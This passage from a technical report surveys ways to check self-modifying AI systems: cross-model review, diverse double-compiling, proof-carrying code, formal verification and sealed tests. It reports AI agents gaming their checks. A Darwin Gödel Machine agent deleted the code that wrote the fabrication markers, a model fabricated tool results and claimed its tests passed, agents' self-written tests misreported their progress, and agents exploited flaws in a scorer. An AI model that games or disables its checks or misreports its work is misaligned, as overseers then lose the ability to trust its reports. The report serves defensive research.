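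Some of these misses were due to unclear specifications rather than poor reviewing. Models from three families all failed to flag the same 57 faulty programs, and two AI raters judged that the written specifications for 44 of them did not determine what the program should do. Adding reviewers would not fix this, but clearer specifications might.

A fresh copy of the model that drafted a code change is the reviewer most likely to share its blind spots. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of self-review with review by a different model on 116 programming problems. The reviewers could rewrite the draft but not run it.

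| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it fixed three programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by reviewing them, but Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts more. GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer in this comparison, made Claude's drafts worse when it rewrote them.

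Outside reviewers also caught more errors in other comparisons, though not necessarily because they were independent. In Dong's test on scientific code, the model that had written the programs caught about 26% of the faulty ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught about 73%. But GPT-5.6 Terra also objected to twice as many correct programs, and the two models ran with different sampling settings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Song could not verify some of the records for the Claude reviews.

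Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another reviewer. In one of Dong's experiments, a simple program checked whether the numbers in a scientific report matched the results file and the run log. It caught all 49 reports with an inconsistency, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three places. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25.

For a major modification, it is sensible to run automatic checks first, then have a strong AI model from a different model family than the drafter review the change. A person who has read the changes then makes the decision. Pereira and colleagues also advise using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide what gets merged.

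### Is the installed program the one under review?

A review is useful only if the operator installs the code that was reviewed. People review source code, the text that programmers write, but computers usually run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could add malicious code that does not appear in the source.

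Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserts a secret way in when the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords at login. The second inserts both additions when the compiler compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both additions from the compiler's source code, because the existing compiler will put them back each time. A reviewer could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects people from untrusted code. An AI system that maintains its own build tools could introduce a fault of this kind, by accident or otherwise, where reviewers of its later changes would not look.

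David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes a way to check a suspect compiler using a second compiler from an unrelated source. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler, A, is supposed to have been compiled from its own source code, S. The checker needs S and a different compiler, T, that can compile it.

1. Compile S with A. The output should be identical to A, bit for bit. If it isn't, the build process varies from run to run or S is not the true source, and the checker has to resolve that first.
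2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should behave as S prescribes.
3. Compile S again, this time with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B should behave identically and produce the same output from S, so C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's trick, B will lack it because T never inserted it, and C will differ from A. T can be slow, and it can even contain a trick of its own, as long as that trick doesn't affect this compilation in the same way. As with two reviewers, the method depends on the two compilers not sharing a fault. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S.

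For programs other than compilers, a simpler method than diverse double-compiling is often enough. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. To make this possible, developers first have to remove harmless sources of variation, such as the date of the build. Several parties can then build the program separately and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes. If an attacker tampers with one company's build machine, it will produce a file that nobody else can reproduce. Diverse double-compiling is still needed because if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program.

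Signed provenance links the steps. The build service records the exact source version, the build steps and the hash of the finished file, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. Before installation, the operator's tools check the signature and compare the hash. The review can have a similar record. CrossAudit, the review system that Dong tested, issues a receipt that ties each verdict to the exact version of the code, the rules the reviewer applied and all of the findings. If anyone edits the code after approval, it no longer matches the receipt. A signature proves only who issued a record, so the AI system must not have access to the signing key or the build service used to certify its changes.

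### Do these methods work for model weights?

Hashes and signatures work as well for weights as for code, so an operator can confirm that the weights on a server are exactly the ones that reviewers tested. But operators often compress weights before use, which creates a new file that needs its own record and tests. Signed provenance only partly works for weights. A developer can record which data, code and starting weights went into a training run, but outsiders have few ways to check that the record is accurate.

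Reproducible builds are much harder to achieve for trained models than for ordinary software. Training involves adding huge quantities of numbers across many processors, and because computers round each result, the order of the additions slightly changes the total. These differences accumulate over a long run. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training, but few outsiders could afford to repeat a frontier training run. A checker could instead repeat a short stretch between two saved copies of the weights and accept a close match, though a small act of tampering might fall within the allowed difference.

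Diverse double-compiling does not work for model training because it relies on there being one correct output. Two untampered compilers built from the same source must produce the same final file, but two untampered training systems given the same data will produce different weights. Thompson's problem still applies, because a model that writes or grades training data for its successor could pass on a fault that appears nowhere in the training code.

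Even with a perfect record, the reviewer could not read the difference between the current model and the candidate. Subtracting the current model's weights from the candidate's gives billions of small numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what the new model will do.

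## Can a change be proved safe before it is made?

Engineers can prove in advance that a code change has a particular safety property if they can state the property precisely and the program is simple enough to reason about. The proof covers every input the program could receive, whereas reviewers and testers cover only what somebody thought to examine. Nobody can yet prove such a property for the overall behavior of a large neural network. The most ambitious proposal would have a system prove that each change to itself is beneficial, not just safe, before making it.

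### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

One part of the machine works on its task, and the other searches for proofs. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the costs and rewards of actions. Another axiom defines the machine's utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

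The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It runs a rewrite only if it has proved a "target theorem" of this form:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current code at time } t_1)$$

Here $u$ is expected utility. The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, so the machine will pass up a small improvement if waiting for a better one has higher expected utility. The machine can rewrite its utility function, but only if it first proves that doing so is useful according to the current one.

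Such a proof doesn't always require calculating the utilities. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the moment it takes to install without calculating its exact benefit.

To find proofs, the machine tries short proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer programs. In phase $i$ of the search, the machine runs every technique whose prior probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with a prior probability of 1/8 gets up to one step in phase 3 and up to 128 steps in phase 10.

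If some technique would find the proof in $f$ steps, the whole search takes time proportional to $f/P(w)$. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in a limited sense, because the factor $1/P(w)$ does not grow as the problems get harder. But that factor can be enormous. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the technique is 20 instructions long, so that $P(w)$ is $10^{-20}$. Even if the technique needs only 1,000 steps, the search will take around $10^{23}$ steps, or about 3,000 years at a trillion steps per second. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems to give the machine at the outset so that it doesn't have to prove them.

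Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the amount of computation the search requires is only one reason. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was working on an implementation. Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved, because his software could pause to inspect itself about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. But automated reasoning tools usually assume that what they are reasoning about doesn't change while they work. A Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the reasoning tool itself and has limited time and memory.

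The axioms about the environment are probably a bigger obstacle. To prove that a new harness will raise its expected utility, a coding agent would need axioms about its users, the software it works on and the language model it calls. Schmidhuber proposes adding the standard axioms of probability to handle real-world uncertainty, but these don't describe how users behave. If an axiom about the world is false, the rewrite may do harm even if the proof is flawless.

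An overseer can require proof of much less than a Gödel machine must prove. For example, proving that a new harness never deletes a file without permission doesn't require a theory of what its users want.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that even this is impossible, usually on the basis of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program number $x$ computes, and let $P$ be a set of such functions, for example the safe ones. If $P$ contains some computable functions but not all of them, then the set

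$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P\}$$

is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can take any program whatsoever and always answer correctly whether its function belongs to $P$. The theorem covers only properties of what a program does. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. Rice's theorem follows because a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem:

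1. Suppose a checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file without permission.
2. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$. Write a new program $N$ that simulates $M$ on $w$ without letting it touch any real files. If the simulation stops, $N$ deletes a file without permission.
3. $N$ breaks the rule exactly when $M$ stops on $w$.
4. The checker's verdict on $N$ would therefore reveal whether $M$ stops on $w$. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every $M$ and $w$, so the checker cannot exist.

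The same construction works for any other property that Rice's theorem covers, with a different action in place of the deletion.

The contradiction arises only because the checker must return a correct yes or no for every program. A checker that can also return "not proved" avoids it. Suppose a harness sends every deletion through one short function that first checks the user's permission. An engineer can prove that this harness obeys the rule by showing that no other code can delete files and that the function always checks permission before deleting.

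A program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete a file without permission if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved, is true. A reviewer can refuse to install it, since nobody needs such a program. But if reviewers refuse every change that has not been proved safe, they will sometimes reject a safe and useful one because nobody can find a proof.

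Schmidhuber gives a similar reply to the objection from Rice's theorem. He says that a Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove, and that people are no better able to prove it. Engineers have proved useful properties of substantial programs that they designed with proof in mind. For example, CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the behavior of the source program.

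### Does self-modification make certification impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that change themselves. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that, for certain rules that make at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

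The theorem is a sound application of Rice's theorem, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A small example meets all of the theorem's conditions. Suppose each program answers two queries. A program is safe if its first answer is 0, and its second answer is a version number. The modification rule adds 2 to the version number. If the version number is odd, the rule also changes the first answer to 1. Otherwise, it leaves the first answer unchanged.

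This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, and no algorithm can predict its effect on every program, because some programs never finish computing their version number. But a safe program that starts at version 0 goes on to versions 2, 4, 6 and so on. These numbers are all even, which is enough to prove that every later version is safe, even though the changes never end.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example also contradicts his conclusion. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification rule produces a version that can answer only one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step. An algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" would be right about the next version of every program known to be safe, yet he claims that no algorithm can make this prediction correctly. For some other modification rules the claim is true, but it only rules out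 a single method that works for all safe programs, so a proof about a particular program may still be possible.

His argument about testing is stronger. For any check that covers only a finite set of a program's inputs and outputs, he constructs a series of versions that each pass the check but misbehave on some other input. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. The argument does not apply to proofs, because a proof checker works from the code, and a proof about the code can cover infinitely many inputs.

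Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although this may take impossibly long. He compares it to chess, which is finite but has about $10^{44}$ positions. He also accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict a system to a small, fixed set of permitted modifications. For example, an agent might be allowed to change how it caches files but not how it checks permissions. He points out that this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a system with access to other people's files.

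### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine that replaces its own proof searcher must also decide whether to trust proofs that its successor has not yet found. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies this problem in a simpler design. Fallenstein and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI.

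The system has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component can suggest another action, but must supply a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If a verifier rejects the proof, the system takes the default action. The designers can see that the system never does worse than the default, provided that everything provable in the underlying mathematical theory, $T$, is true.

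Now suppose the system wants to build a successor with the same design. It has to make the designers' argument for itself, inside $T$. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The system then needs $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, meaning "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", for any claim $\varphi$ that the successor might rely on. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible for a useful theory:

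$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The theorem follows from one of Gödel's results, that a consistent theory able to express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. Add the assumption "not $\varphi$" to $T$, and call the resulting theory $S$. Then $S$ proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
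3. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" to it cannot cause a contradiction. $S$ can follow this reasoning, so $S$ proves that $S$ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, $S$ must be inconsistent. "Not $\varphi$" therefore contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Let $\varphi(a)$ be the claim that action $a$ is at least as good as the default, and let $\Box\varphi(a)$ be the claim that $\varphi(a)$ is provable in $T$. If a system that reasons in $T$ could prove that every such proof its successor might find is correct, $T$ would prove $\Box\varphi(a) \rightarrow \varphi(a)$ for every action. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove $\varphi(a)$ for every action, including wiping every disk the system can reach. A system that reasons in a sound theory therefore can't approve a successor on the grounds that the successor will act only on proofs in the same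 theory. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, blocks even obviously harmless rewrites.

A thought experiment in the same paper shows that the obstacle can also prevent a failure. A system has to make sure that somebody presses a button, but it doesn't matter when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice again. If the system trusts its future self completely, it can argue that waiting is acceptable because its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. The same argument works at every step, so the system never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A system that can't trust its future self completely can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

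Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the obstacle in 2013, considered a partial solution using a series of theories. $T_0$ is the standard set of axioms for mathematics, and each $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. A system that reasons in $T_7$ can trust a successor that reasons in $T_6$, which can trust one that reasons in $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the system reaches $T_0$ and cannot justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory.

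They consider another result more promising. Logicians can construct an endless series of sound theories in which each one trusts the next, so the system can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every future time, and a computer must be able to check the condition for any given time. One of their examples is that the AI has not destroyed the world by that time. This restriction is tolerable for oversight because many safety requirements have the same form.

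Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need to be very confident about source code. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not automatically help, as they report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties, and Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind.

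All of this work concerns a system that must establish that its successors can be trusted. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the general problem as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

An outside verifier has an easier job. Suppose it receives a new harness along with a proof that the harness never deletes a file without permission. The verifier only needs to check that proof, not show that every proof the harness might later accept will be correct. When the harness proposes its next change, the verifier can check a new proof.

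People still have to believe that the verifier's own theory is sound, and they can't prove this within the theory. But mathematicians already rely on the same standard axioms, and no one has found a contradiction in them so far. The arrangement fails if a system can modify its verifier, so the property to prove should include that the new version cannot install code without the verifier's approval. Even with repeated checks, mistakes in the specification or the verifier can accumulate over a long series of changes.

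### Who has to find the proof?

The drafter can supply the proof, even if nobody trusts the drafter. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this approach, called proof-carrying code, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. One early use was for packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system. A faulty filter could crash the whole machine, so the operating system needed a reason to run a stranger's code. The process has four steps:

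1. The operator publishes a safety policy, such as "never write outside your assigned memory".
2. The drafter writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operator's checker works out from the program it received exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. The checker goes through the proof line by line and accepts the program only if every line is a valid step.

The third step prevents the drafter from getting a program accepted with a proof about a different one. If somebody later alters the program, the proof will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

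Proof-carrying code also answers one of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments. He claims that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a checker only has to apply fixed rules to each line, and its code can be short enough for people to examine thoroughly. He discusses proof-carrying code himself, and rightly points out that the operator will have to reject some safe programs because their proofs are too complex.

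The operator still has to trust the checker, the rules that connect the program to the claim, and the hardware. The checker must also reject proofs that assume what they are meant to show. Most proof languages have a command that lets an engineer skip a difficult step and return to it later. A drafter trying only to get a program accepted might leave this command in the proof or add a convenient axiom.

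### Can AI systems write verified code?

The main objection to proof-carrying code has always been the labor of writing the proofs, which can be many times longer than the program. AI systems could greatly reduce that labor. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages.

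| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three sets contain different problems, so the success rates are not directly comparable. Part of the difference is probably because Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automated solver, whereas in Lean the model usually has to write more of the proof itself. The models did best in Dafny, but a Dafny user has to trust a large solver and the software that translates programs for it, while Lean's core checker is small.

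Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on the narrower task of verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Their results date from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark's problems are mostly self-contained exercises, which are far easier to specify than an agent's harness with its network connections, outside libraries and calls to a language model.

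That benchmark gave models the specifications. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the specifications as well as the code and proofs for 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote correct code for most tasks, but its specifications were both sound and complete for only about half. It wrote a successful proof on the first attempt for fewer than 5%. Proof-writing may improve quickly because a checker gives the model immediate and reliable feedback, but no checker can verify that a specification captures what people want.

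### The specification gap

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may omit something important. Suppose an agent drafts a new function for deleting files. The function takes the list of stored files, the files the user has asked to delete, and a test of whether the user may delete a given file. It returns the files that will remain.

```python
def remaining_files(stored, requested, may_delete):
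    return [f for f in stored if not may_delete(f)]
```

The specification has two requirements:

1. If the user requested a file's deletion and may delete it, the file does not remain.
2. If a stored file is one that the user may not delete, the file remains.

When a user asks to delete one old draft, the function deletes every file that the user has permission to delete. It still meets both requirements for every possible input. It meets the first because the files it removes include any requested file that the user may delete, and it meets the second because it keeps every stored file that the user may not delete. A proof checker would accept this argument.

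The specification needs a third requirement, that a file remains if the user didn't request its deletion. People leave out such requirements because they seem too obvious to state. A drafter that searches for any program with a valid proof can produce one that violates an unstated requirement, especially since the faulty function is shorter and easier to verify than the correct one. A reviewer might notice that the code never uses `requested`, but a similar omission would be much harder to spot in a program of 10,000 lines.

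Adding the third requirement would still not cover every hazard. The specification treats `may_delete` as a fixed test, so it cannot describe permissions that change while the program is running. The faster harness proposed earlier would check permissions once at the start of a session and reuse the result. Under this specification, an engineer could give a valid proof that it deletes exactly the same files as the old one, yet it would keep deleting files for a user whose access an administrator had withdrawn during the session.

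The current version of a system can sometimes serve as the specification for a new one, as in equivalence checking of circuits, so people do not have to list every requirement. But this works only for changes that are meant to leave behavior the same, and it preserves any faults in the current version. For much of what people want from an AI system, such as giving honest advice, nobody has a precise specification.

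An independent reviewer should write the specification, or at least approve it, before the drafter starts on the proof, for the same reason that the drafter should not judge its own draft. The hazard analysis is the best place for the reviewer to begin. In the permissions example, it would lead the reviewer to require a permission check at the moment of each deletion.

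## Can the system's own tests be trusted?

When nobody can write a precise specification, reviewers have to rely on tests. An AI system that can edit its own code may also be able to change those tests or the records they depend on. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own harness.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes fabricated tool use when its context grew very long. Instead of running a project's tests, it wrote a command and an invented result as plain text, then reported that all the tests had passed. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. To detect fabrication, they had the harness add special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. The model's own text should never contain these markers, so a marker there meant that the model had imitated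 a tool call.

Each new agent attempted three coding tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding fabrication. If it fabricated nothing, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried removing tool results from the model's text when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. This left the detector with nothing to find, although the model could still fabricate tool use.

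Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification, because the agents cheated this way more often when the code was visible. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the markers. The edit replaced the markers with what a comment in the code called a "structured format", so a hurried reviewer could easily have mistaken it for tidying. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical equivalent. If a robot moves its camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view, the success checker will give the wrong answer even though its code is intact.

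### When an agent writes both the program and its tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of the tests as well. Each agent started with a weak program for playing an Atari video game and some tests for it, and could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The agent saw the results of its own tests but never saw the researchers' separate evaluation, which ran the final program for 30 complete games under altered conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action.

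GPT-5.5's final Pong program scored a perfect 1.00 on the agent's own tests but -21.0 in the hidden evaluation, which means it lost every point. Random play scores -20.7, and the human reference score is 14.6. Across seven models and five games, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its agent's own tests, yet 15 of the 35 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation.

A self-score of 1.00 usually means that the program passed all the agent's own tests, not that it mastered the game. An agent could get that score by testing only that the paddle moves. The altered conditions may also explain part of the gap, since the agents did not know about them. But the self-score doesn't help an overseer, because it is close to its maximum for both good and hopeless programs.

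Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 1.00.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules for making self-written tests stricter. One let an agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models compared on Breakout, each rule gave a lower average score than no rule. An agent can add demanding tests that have little to do with playing well.

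### Sealing the test

A sealed test is one that the system being judged can neither see, write nor alter. Guo and colleagues added one that compares each candidate with the incumbent on hidden games. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide what goes into service. If the incumbent scores $b$ and the candidate scores $c$, the system accepts the candidate when

$$c \geq b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho|b|)$$

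The last term allows for bad luck. If $\rho$ is 10% and $\delta_{\min}$ is 1, a program that scores 18 can replace one that scores 20, but a program that scores 17 cannot. After a rejection, the system keeps both the old program and the old tests.

The method has four conditions:

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent has no say in the test cases or playing conditions | It could choose easy ones |
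| The agent cannot see the cases, conditions or scores | It could tailor the program to them |
| The agent learns only "accept" or "reject" | It could treat the score as a new target |
| A clearly worse candidate does not replace the incumbent | The system would measure a regression and adopt it anyway |

Each Breakout result below is the average score over three runs, followed by half the difference between the best and worst scores. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference score is 30.5.

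| Model | No protection | Agent's own tests decide | Sealed test | Sealed test, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
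| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better on average with the sealed test than with no protection, but three runs are too few to show by how much. Doubao's best and worst runs with the sealed test were 52 points apart. Gemini is the only model for which these figures guarantee that the worst run with the sealed test beat the best run without protection. Revealing the scores never raised the average and sometimes lowered it a lot, though with this much spread some of those drops could be due to chance.

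A smaller Breakout comparison gave four models the same number of proposals under each method. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided, and 15.4 with the sealed test. Most of the gain came from being able to reject a candidate and keep the old version, which the agent's own tests also allowed. The main evidence for sealing is therefore the larger experiment, where the sealed test had the higher average for all five models that completed both.

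On Pong, the sealed test raised GPT-5.5's result from -21 to -6 and Gemini's from -16 to -4, while DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at -21. An acceptance test can preserve a good program only after the agent has found one.

### How much can the visible evidence reveal?

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any acceptance rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the share of good changes that the rule rejects and $\beta$ the share of bad changes that it accepts. Then

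$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the visible evidence differs between good and bad changes. An observation such as "all tests pass" can have a different probability after a good change than after a bad one, and TV is the largest such difference for any observation. A TV of 0 means the evidence looks the same in both cases, and a TV of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

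To prove the bound, suppose the rule rejects a change whenever the evidence falls in some set $R$. It rejects good changes with probability $\alpha$ and bad ones with probability $1-\beta$. The gap between these probabilities is $1-\beta-\alpha$, and by definition no such gap can exceed TV. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose all the agent's tests pass after 90% of good changes and 70% of bad ones, and no other visible evidence separates the two any better. TV is then 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A rule that accepts a change when all the tests pass will reject 10% of good changes and accept 70% of bad ones, for a total of 0.8, the minimum. A stricter rule that accepts no more than 20% of bad changes would have to reject at least 60% of good ones. Accepting everything gives a total of 1, so this evidence is only slightly better than none.

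Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not show that self-produced evidence is always this weak. The strength of evidence for a change depends on whether a bad change could also produce it, so a valid formal proof is strong evidence even when the drafter wrote it. Likewise, sealing a test doesn't help if good and bad changes score alike on it.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measured how often programs that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task accept failed runs or reject successful ones. One program accepted 4 of 42 failed runs and rejected 8 of 38 successful ones, so its two error rates add up to about 0.31. This estimate is rough because all four false acceptances came from a single task. Weaker programs picked worse changes, but with only 20 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

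### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that cannot change how it is graded. The system can propose edits to its prompts, tools, memory and self-improvement procedure, but its agents cannot write to the kernel, a separate part that contains the scorers, the hidden test data and the version history. The kernel also records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's account, which would have defeated the marker trick.

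A self-modification takes effect only if its scores on the visible and hidden tasks each fall by no more than 0.03 from the old version's, and if it costs at most 1.5 times as much to run. A gain of more than 0.3 waits for human review, because a jump that large may be a sign of cheating. Only one self-written change went through this process. It scored 0.944 on the visible tasks, compared with 0.927 for the old version, and tied on the hidden ones, but the kernel rejected it because it cost twice as much to run. Nobody yet knows how well this process would hold up over a long series of changes.

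Keeping the scorer out of the agents' reach did not prevent faults in its rules, which agents exploited four times, usually within one iteration. One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. An agent claimed to have reached a single parameter in two and a half minutes, but it had moved four others into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. In two of the four cases, the agents' reports mentioned the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those reports is an extra check that takes little effort, though it depends on the agents reporting honestly.

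The Infinity Machine can also run without human involvement, and then an agent writes the scorer. The kernel tries the scorer on cases with known answers, a second agent looks for ways to fool it, and a third checks the final result without seeing the scorer. In one such run, the agents had to design a network that sorts 31 inputs using as few comparisons as possible, where the known record was 180. The agent that wrote the scorer entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so worse networks got higher scores. A record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364, below the 0.455 for a network with 180.

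The checks missed this because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks, not whether it ranked better ones higher. No agent found a 179-comparison network, so the mistake did no harm. Ganesan had made the same mistake in a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work.

A similar fault did affect the results in *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which describes a self-improving detector of medical deepfakes. A function's arguments were in the wrong order, so the acceptance test scored the versions with and without each proposed change as a tie, and every proposal passed. The main evaluation used different code and showed nothing unusual. The bug lowered the system's final accuracy by 17.5 points. Before relying on an acceptance test, an overseer should give it a change known to be harmful and confirm that the test rejects it.

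### A robot agent's faulty success check

When an agent saves a test for later use, one mistake can affect everything it learns afterwards. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write control programs for robots and keep useful routines in a library. In one set of simulated trials, the researchers withheld the instructions and the official judge. The agents had to invent their own practice tasks before seeing the real ones.

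Luo and colleagues describe an agent that saved a routine for checking whether an attempt had succeeded. The routine marked 699 later attempts as successful, but 91% of those had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the routine. This was a single run in simulation, so it does not show how common such failures are. The low success rate suggests but does not establish that the routine hurt performance, since the other two runs differed by about eight percentage points.

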